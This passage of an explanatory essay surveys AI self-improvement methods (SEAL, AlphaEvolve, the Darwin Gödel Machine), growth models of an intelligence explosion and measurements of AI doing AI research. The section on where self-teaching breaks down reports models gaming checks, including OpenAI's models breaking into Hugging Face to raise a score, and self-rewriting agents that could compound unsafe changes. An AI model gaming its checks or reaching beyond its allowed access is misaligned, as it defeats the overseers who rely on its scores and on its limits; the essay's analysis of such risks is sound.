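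The model also gets a reward for setting useful exercises. If it solves its own exercise in a fraction p of its attempts, the reward for setting it is 1 − p. The exception is that it gets no reward for exercises it always or never solves. An exercise it solves twice in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75, and one it solves seven times gets 0.125. This pushes the model towards exercises it can only just solve, and away from those it would learn nothing from under DeepSeek's method.

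Zhao and colleagues started with a seven-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen model that specialises in code. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems, which used 57,000 of them, averaged 48.6. The Qwen model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code.

These results are less dramatic than "zero data" suggests. Alibaba's conventionally trained chat version of Qwen already scored 46.7. When the researchers started with Meta's Llama model, their method raised the average from 16.0 to 19.2, while human-selected problems raised it to 20.5. The gains also grew with the size of the starting model, with coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gaining 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. All of them had already learned from human text and code. People also chose the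 three types of exercise, the programming language and the formula for the rewards. Beyond that, the only example the researchers gave was a program that returned its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

A model can also write its own training material. In SEAL, a system that Zweiger and colleagues built, a model reads a passage and writes notes listing facts that follow from it. A program trains the model on those notes, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. The researchers repeat this with several sets of notes, then train the model to write notes like those that led to the best score.

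Without training on the passages, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised its score only to 33.5%. Training on its own notes raised the score to 39.7%, and after two rounds of practice at writing notes, it reached 47.0%. Training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. SEAL's advantage over GPT-4.1's notes was clearer when the model had to absorb 200 passages at once, at 43.8% against 39.4%.

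In a separate test on visual puzzles, the model chose its own training settings, and its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%. But the test used only eight puzzles with five attempts at each, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings designed by people.

People supplied SEAL's passages, its test questions and answers, and the procedure that changes the weights. A follow-up study, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that a model could in principle write any code to modify itself, including code that collects new data or changes the software around the model. But its experiments, like SEAL's, let the model write only training data and a few settings, and kept the update procedure fixed.

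### Programs that rewrite programs

AlphaEvolve produces better programs rather than a better language model. It keeps a collection of programs that attempt a given task. In each round, it gives some of the better ones to Google's Gemini models, which write modified versions. Another program, the evaluator, runs and scores the new versions, and AlphaEvolve adds the best to the collection. A person has to supply the instructions, a starting program and the evaluator, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains.

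Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, according to *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The obvious method takes 64, and one that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Google also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Google's models may not be essential to such results. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

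AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. The calculation therefore took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only roughly 5%.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites its own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 and which would change its code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for most changes, so the new system tests each change instead. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read and edit files and run commands. The agent reviews records of its past attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement to its own software and writes it. The system then tests the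 new agent and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code.

Any agent in the archive can become the parent of the next one, though the system favours those with high scores and few offspring. Keeping older agents available lets the system recover from bad changes. Two of the changes that led to the best agent lowered the score at first, and a system that built only on its top scorer would probably have discarded them.

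After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real faults in software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were ones a good engineer might make. For example, the agent became able to replace a few words in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The changes also helped other models, which is good evidence that they were not specific to one model. A newer language model scored 19.0% on SWE-bench with the original software and 59.5% with the improved software.

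The language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents all stayed the same. A single run took about two weeks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, because an agent that scores badly today may still be the best starting point for later ones.

### Where self-teaching breaks down

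All of these methods need a reliable way to tell success from failure, and many fields don't have one. A program can check a multiplication, but not whether a new law is fair or a novel is good. Even in mathematics, specifying what to check can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

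A model can mark its own work, for example by treating its most common answer as correct. But if six of its ten answers contain the same mistake, this method rewards the mistake. Zweiger and colleagues argue that such methods are limited by the model's current ability to judge, and that learning from outside data is more promising. The check also has to be quick. The rules of Go determine the result as soon as a game ends, while SEAL needs 30 to 45 seconds to test one set of notes, and trials of new drugs take years.

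Training also rewards a model for exploiting any difference between the check and what people want. A model asked to write a program that fits ten examples can write one that just lists the ten answers. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by hiding half of the examples until the program is finished. Closing every loophole in a realistic task is much harder. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a higher score. Zhang and colleagues warn that a system that rewrites itself could make such problems worse with each generation if its tests leave out something important, like safety. They ran their agents in isolation, watched the changes and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

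A model that trains on its own unchecked output can deteriorate, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand sentences a model writes. If its successor trains on only a thousand of those sentences, there is about a 37% chance that none contains the fact, and the successor can't recover a fact it never saw. If each model trains the next in this way, the chance that the fact has disappeared after ten generations is about 84%. Common facts survive much longer, so the models' output becomes more and more uniform.

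Model collapse threatens a model that trains on its own output with nothing added from outside. It does not rule out self-teaching, because filtering and fresh information can both counteract it. AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on its own games, but the rules of Go determined who had won each one. SEAL's notes helped even before the model had practised writing them, because they drew on passages that people had written.

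The remaining problem is that ordinary models stop learning once they are in use, which Bostrom compares to a recruit's endless first day. A company can save notes from one conversation and show them to the model in the next, but this doesn't change the model's underlying abilities. Updating the weights after every conversation would be more powerful, but the same weights store everything the model knows, so a change that improves one thing can damage another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a series of passages and updated it after each, it gradually got worse at questions about the earlier ones. It did not collapse completely, even though they had not trained it to retain what it had learned. They suggest penalising updates that cause forgetting.

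Attempts to get around this problem have so far left much of it unsolved. The 2026 follow-up to SEAL considers a wider range of changes a model might make to itself, but better updates can still erase what the model learned from earlier ones. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and revises its own software tools while it works on a task. This is a real form of learning during use, but it avoids catastrophic forgetting only because it improves the software around the model and leaves the weights alone.

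### Learning and improving the way of learning

After 40 days of practice, AlphaGo Zero played far better Go, but it was still learning by the procedure its designers had given it on the first day. AlphaEvolve made training future Gemini models slightly cheaper, but it learned nothing itself in the process. Teaching itself and improving how AI systems are made are therefore separate things a system can do. Recursive self-improvement requires the improvements to feed back into the process that produces the next system.

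The model in SEAL teaches itself to a small extent, because it gets better with practice at writing its own training material. However, rounds after the second brought diminishing returns.

Zhang and colleagues tested the difference. In one version of their experiment, the original agent wrote all the changes, however good its offspring became. The offspring improved at first, but progress soon tapered off. In the full version, improved agents wrote the next changes, and scores rose higher. This suggests that the agents had become better at improving agents as well as at fixing software. The result fits the researchers' assumption that skill at one carries over to the other because both are programming tasks. That assumption may not hold for a system that learns medicine or law.

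*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that two related systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also let the agent edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept that procedure fixed, along with a larger part, the language model that writes the changes. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains this model, but they left that for future work because the training takes so much computing power. Until a system does so, the limits of a model that people trained will cap how far it can improve. Even then, each improvement might be harder than the last.

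## Would self-improvement run away?

Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but that passage doesn't address how much harder the design work might become. Better designers get more done in a month, but designers also tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one usually takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up with every round if the designers improve faster than the work gets harder; otherwise it slows down, even without human involvement.

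### The premise that matters most

Chalmers's version of Good's argument goes from (1) human-level AI to (2) AI more intelligent than any human, and then to (3) AI as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument depends mostly on the step from (2) to (3). Overtaking the best human might take one good idea, or just a bigger computer. Reaching (3) from there takes a long series of improvements, each large enough to keep the series going. Chalmers therefore assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designers could then design one 10% more intelligent than itself.

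After fifty rounds of 10% gains, the latest machine would be about 117 times as intelligent as the original designers. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next round, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would still design a better one, as Good said, but there would be no intelligence explosion, because the total gain would never exceed about 21%, however many rounds there were.

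### A growth model

A 10% gain in intelligence is hard to define, so later researchers have modelled research output instead. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine AI systems that can do all the work of human AI researchers, and hold the number of chips fixed. Only software can then improve, which they define as everything except the chips, including training methods, data and model design. They count software as having doubled when the AI researchers get as much done as twice as many would have before.

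In the simplest illustration, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power an AI needs. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AIs. If the next halving takes four papers, the two AIs also need two months, and the pace of progress stays the same. If it takes fewer than four, progress speeds up; three papers, for example, would take them a month and a half. If it takes more than four, progress slows down; six papers would take them three months.

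Eth and Davidson capture this with a single number, r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total of all research done so far doubles. Suppose that r stays constant and that ten AIs working for a month achieve as much as one working for ten months. For software to double, total research then has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the software doing the work is twice as productive by then, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first one takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

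| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 40 months |
| 1 | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

At r = 2, successive doublings take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months and so on, an infinite series that adds up to about 41 months. The first ten doublings take nearly all of that time, and the next ten take less than six weeks. Growth is exponential at r = 1 and hyperbolic at any higher constant value. Chalmers's speed explosion is the extreme case in which the research never gets harder.

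Improvements could not go on forever. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best, and r must fall to zero as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit lies just above the human level. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while by 2025 developers were training the largest models with close to 10^26. If a person can learn so much with a hundredth of the computation, much more efficient training should be possible. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, but it suggests that an explosion could go a long way before reaching the limit. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include the distance to the limit in a more detailed version of the model.

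Training time could slow the process well before that. Developers need months to train a leading model, and a doubling can't take four days if every new version needs two months of training. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later run took three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. But developers could not use the same gains to make the model more capable, so the acceleration would be weaker.

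A value of r below 1 would still allow rapid progress at first. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would become about 30 times better within a year. Eth and Davidson think a first doubling could plausibly be as short as a month because a company that can train a leading model can also run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and probably millions within a few years. They concede that the first fully capable AI researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of human thought. In that case, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

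### Estimates of the returns to research

We can estimate r before automated researchers exist, because human researchers have been improving software for decades. If, for example, their cumulative work doubles every 14 months while the software's efficiency doubles every 10, r is 1.4.

That is the central estimate for image recognition from the research institute Epoch AI, which measured research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. The uncertainty range is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch's central estimates for four other fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most of these are above 1, but several are close enough to 1 that a different method could move them to the other side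 of it. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper that Davidson co-wrote, initially gave 1.51 for linear programming because it used a simpler calculation.

Eth and Davidson then adjust r upward for two things the estimates leave out. They think improvements made after the main training, such as better software around the model, might as much as double r, and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. This raises their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical researchers had a growing supply of chips for their experiments and the automated researchers would not.

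The ends of that range are the top and bottom rows of the table, so the best guess covers both a thousandfold improvement in 40 months and one that takes a millennium. Without the upward adjustments, the same cut for fixed hardware would take the image-recognition figure from 1.4 to 0.7, which is below the threshold. Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion between 30% and 60% if AI has already automated the research, the number of chips stays fixed and people don't intervene. That is a reasonable reading of such uncertain evidence, though it depends a lot on their judgement of how much the measurements leave out.

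The model also assumes that twice as many copies of an AI do twice as much research. When Davidson's co-author presented *Rebooting the singularity* online, a commenter objected that identical copies have identical blind spots, so a company staffed by them would be a "groupthink factory". The co-author asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented engineer, instead of hiring more people. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and specialise, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but not for thousands. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that parallel work usually loses some efficiency, and that allowing for this would bring both the fast and the slow curves closer to the exponential one.

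### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Suppose a thousand AI researchers share enough chips for ten large experiments a week. If progress depends on running experiments, adding another thousand researchers will just lengthen the queue. But extra researchers will still help if they can choose the ten experiments more carefully or learn the same things from smaller ones.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly companies switch between two inputs when relative prices change. Suppose computing power becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers. If companies then use about 26% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is about 2.6, and either input can largely replace the other. If they use only 1% more, the elasticity is 0.1, and they need the two in nearly fixed proportions.

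Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that whether a software-only explosion happens depends on whether this number is above 1. If this number is above 1, an explosion happens when r is also above 1, as in Eth and Davidson's model. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of chips eventually limits research however many AIs there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improved that human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

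They estimated the elasticity from the staff, wages and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two contradictory answers. When they measured computing power by the number of operations, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that labour can replace chips. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run on models near the size of its best one, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

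The estimates disagree because models grew so much over the decade. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee. If computing power itself is the useful input, companies seem to have been replacing expensive labor with cheap computing power. But experiments on near-frontier models needed more and more computing power, so the price of each one rose even faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

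Neither version is clearly right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of the best models should have made no difference, and instead the result changed completely. The second relies on a very rough assumption: Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. A wrong ratio would not matter if it were constant, but if it changed over the decade, the number of possible experiments changed too, and the second estimate could be badly off. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

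Eth and Davidson offer two reasons to think that AI systems doing research could get around a shortage of chips. The first is that better software lets each experiment use less computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's second model this doesn't help, because better software also makes the best AI models more advanced, and experiments have to scale up with them. The second reason is that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Even this doesn't remove the limit if AI systems extrapolate only as well as people do. They would have to keep getting better at it as the best models grew, and no historical data can show whether they would.

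### The case against runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not adequately justified such fast growth. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that growth would then accelerate for long enough to leave people far behind. One of Bostrom's models has intelligence heading to infinity after a year and a half. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, and by month 17.9 the system is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start. Thorstad says such a claim needs excellent evidence, because many quantities that grow quickly for a while, such as world population, later level off.

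His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so eventually only the wary ones are left. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was less than one. Thorstad also cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, companies kept up that pace only by increasing their research effort eighteen-fold.

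These findings show that research gets harder, but they do not rule out an explosion. Chip capacity doubled 21 or 22 times over that period, so an eighteen-fold increase in the work per doubling means each doubling took roughly 14% more work than the one before. In the growth model, a self-improving loop slows down only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before. The 14% corresponds to an r of about 5, and Eth and Davidson cite estimates of 5 to 7 for computer hardware. The calculation shows that research can become much harder overall without slowing progress if the workforce keeps doubling. It doesn't show that hardware was ever about to explode, because chip designers needed new factories and could not double their own numbers every time chips improved.

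Thorstad also argues, according to *Summary*, a digest of his paper, that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. If productivity fell by 5% per round, only about 8% would remain after fifty rounds. But the workforce in the model also compounds, and fifty doublings would far more than offset that loss. A small decline would therefore prevent the explosion only if something else, such as a shortage of chips, stopped the workforce from growing or being useful.

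Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. All the estimates of r come from the past, but the argument for superintelligence needs r to stay above 1 through many future doublings. *Rebooting the singularity* responds partly by arguing that a weaker version of the hypothesis has better support and is nearly as worrying for safety, which seems right. By Thorstad's own arithmetic, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, without any increase in its percentage growth rate. His arguments are much stronger against intelligence becoming infinite on a particular date than against a change on that scale.

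The AI researcher François Chollet raises a different objection in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that intelligence is always adapted to a body, an environment and a culture, and that a better brain on its own achieves little. A human brain would probably not help an octopus live as an octopus. People think with language, books and instruments that earlier generations made, and people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things. Chollet adds that science already improves itself, because it produces better tools for scientists, yet its progress seems steady even though its resources grow exponentially.

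Chollet makes a good case that a machine could not think its way to superintelligence in isolation, but it is less clear that his argument applies to an AI company. The company's systems would start with most of what people have written and have the chips, code and test results that human researchers use. A million copies could build on one another's work much as scientists do. Their environment would also suit the task, because AI research is done mostly on computers. The environment matters more for research that depends on the outside world, such as drug trials. Human science relies on a workforce of people, whose numbers don't grow with each discovery. Its steady progress is therefore compatible with an r well above 1, as the history of chips shows.

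In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that understanding of a natural system slows as scientists go deeper into it, because they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. They called this the "complexity brake" and expected it to delay human-level AI for a long time, because they thought engineers would first need a detailed scientific understanding of human thought. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design could not be so complex, since the genome that specifies it contains a modest amount of information and the brain repeats the same structures many times.

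Later progress counted against Allen and Greaves on this point. Developers trained large networks on text and produced language models that write computer programs and prove theorems, without a detailed theory of how people think. The brake could still apply as a form of diminishing returns. Each improvement to a future AI's design might require it to understand an increasingly complicated system, which would lower r. The historical estimates of r already include any slowing that complexity has caused human researchers so far, but that slowing could get worse.

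### What would be exploding?

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises quickly and far beyond the human level, from an intelligence singularity, in which it becomes infinite in a finite time. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on mathematical definitions of intelligence, thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent such a singularity. But today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the Earth into the best possible computer would still produce a vastly different world.

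Intelligence may have a limit, whatever the hardware. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake cannot improve by thinking more. If there is a best possible way to make decisions in general, intelligence has a similar limit, at least when measured by the quality of decisions. Such a limit would rule out infinite intelligence, but it would prevent an explosion only if it were close to the human level. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that, because humans were just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

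Hutter also asks who would notice an intelligence explosion. Suppose a whole society of simulated people runs on a computer, and somebody makes the computer a thousand times faster. The simulated people notice nothing, because their clocks have sped up along with their thoughts. The simulation soon becomes too fast for people outside to follow. It might look like random noise to them, since perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if nobody inside or outside experiences one. The puzzle is real for a sealed simulation but less serious for AI that works in the human world, because people could see the new medicines or weapons even if they couldn't follow the reasoning behind them.

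The growth models mostly measure something closer to speed than to intelligence. Thorstad considers the claim that AI became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. That is 25 doublings, one every two years, which is just Moore's law, and he reasonably asks what kind of intelligence could have grown so much. In Eth and Davidson's model, a doubling of software is likewise a doubling of research output. Whitfill and Wu say their version implies explosive growth in the number of AIs, but in the intelligence of each one only with a further assumption. An r above 1 might therefore produce a vast number of good researchers well before it produced a mind as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's.

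### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In September 2026 nine economists tried to calculate how strong the feedback already was. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for everything from slight feedback to full automation. They test for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Full automation does not guarantee such acceleration, and they criticise Good for assuming that it does.

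Some researchers describe AI progress as a loop: better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and more research produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which the result changes when the cause changes by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the loop's overall strength, which must be above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

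Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because both the efficiency of algorithms and the research effort behind them had been roughly tripling each year. This return is much the same ratio as r, except that it counts computing power as part of the effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the acceleration continues only if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort. That requires about 15% more research effort for each point, and one point is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

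The available evidence suggests less. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the strength of the loop about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

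The fourfold estimate is probably too high, as they acknowledge, because it relies on engineers' self-reports. It also refers to individual tasks, and research depends on chips as well as labour, so a fourfold gain on tasks adds less than that to research as a whole. Both corrections strengthen the conclusion. If the real gain were twofold, for example, the figure would be about 4% per point.

A higher return to research could push the finding the other way. The value of 1 comes from an estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate, of ten times a year, for all of model development. If that is right and research effort is still only tripling, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below their 9%. The finding therefore depends on which estimate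 of past progress is used. In an earlier note for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. In the same equations, a constant strength of 0.56 would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would with extra staff and chips alone (1/(1 − 0.56)). More capable models also earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, creating another loop. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of the calculation because it works more slowly, but it could raise the total strength above 1 even if the software loop stayed below 1.

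The acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose a training process has two parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The whole process would still cost about half as much as before, because the other part would be no cheaper. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many researchers think such agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If so, progress might surge on the problems AI can solve, then stall until AI can solve the others. A shortage of good data could have a similar effect.

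Some algorithms may also help only on larger computers. Most progress so far has come from methods that work best at the largest scale, so further improvements might help much less if the supply of chips stopped growing. But researchers may have concentrated on such methods only because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have had a reason to look for others.

Cunningham and colleagues think that a near-term acceleration would probably be narrow. AI improves most easily at tasks that a program can check, such as making code run faster, and improving algorithms requires the same skills. AI could therefore become much better at AI research and mathematics while improving slowly at messier work. But they add that a narrow system might discover how to learn efficiently during use, which could quickly spread its progress to other fields.

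The threshold may be hard to see from the outside. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement with a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, gains compound from one generation of AI to the next. Crossing 1 is not tied to a particular level of capability, and it can happen before progress visibly accelerates. Rapid progress can also have other causes, such as a large purchase of chips, so a year of impressive new models would not show whether the threshold had been crossed.

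Better data from the companies would help more. Cunningham and colleagues found almost nothing public about how much AI developers spend on running models to do their own research, which is one of the main inputs to their calculation. They also suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power to find out how well one can replace the other. Since that would be expensive, companies could start by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as many chips, or both.

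## How far has AI begun to build AI?

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders see some of its private data on this question. A small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold it had set for this kind of acceleration. But at the end of November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI still could not build AI without people.

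Different measures of AI's role in building AI are easy to confuse. For example, a model might write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up its research much, if the researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model may spend only minutes on them.

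The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on 66 short new tasks and on two existing collections of longer problems in software and machine learning. Each model attempted every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve relating each model's success rate to the logarithm of the time people took. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

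One way to write the curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b controls how steeply success falls. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which are more relevant to anyone relying on a model. In this example, the 80% horizon is half an hour.

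In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. METR has since added newer models:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
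| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The original paper put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months and noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. In METR's January figures, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. METR's March correction lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth, which is only about a month's progress at that rate.

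The last row is a lower bound because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, the results don't show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so the horizon depends on how METR extends the curve beyond the data. METR could add longer tasks, but they are expensive. For example, timing three specialists on a week-long task costs three weeks of pay.

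A model with a 16-hour horizon also could not necessarily replace a researcher for two days. It would fail half of the tasks of that length, and the tests consist of software problems with clear goals. An AI researcher also has to decide which problem is worth two days of work and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug.

### Who does the research?

AI companies have also tried to measure how much of their own work AI does. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

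That is a very large change in how programmers work, but we can infer little from it about the speed of research. If writing code takes 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the team works only about 1.6 times as fast, because the other 60% takes as long as before.

In September Anthropic published a measure that covers more of the work. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and no area measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, an obvious weakness. It also found that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. AI can lead more of the work without doubling the pace, because the tasks a company hands over first may not be the ones that were slowing it down.

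On 6 September, OpenAI similarly announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still set the priorities and turn them into well-defined tasks. Even among the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, more than half needed a person to step in.

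In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on less well-defined work by giving them the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Still, the result fits a pattern in which AI is better at carrying out research than at judging it. In his essay on the missing intelligence explosion, Naam likewise reads OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat.

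*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes similar evidence from a biology exercise in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released on 9 November. Participants worked with the model on open-ended scientific problems, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model. For Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier, the estimate was 8.4 days.

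The model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". It cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overstated the originality of minor variations on existing work. No submission has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Experts with such an assistant could save weeks of reading and calculation, but they would have to choose among its ideas themselves.

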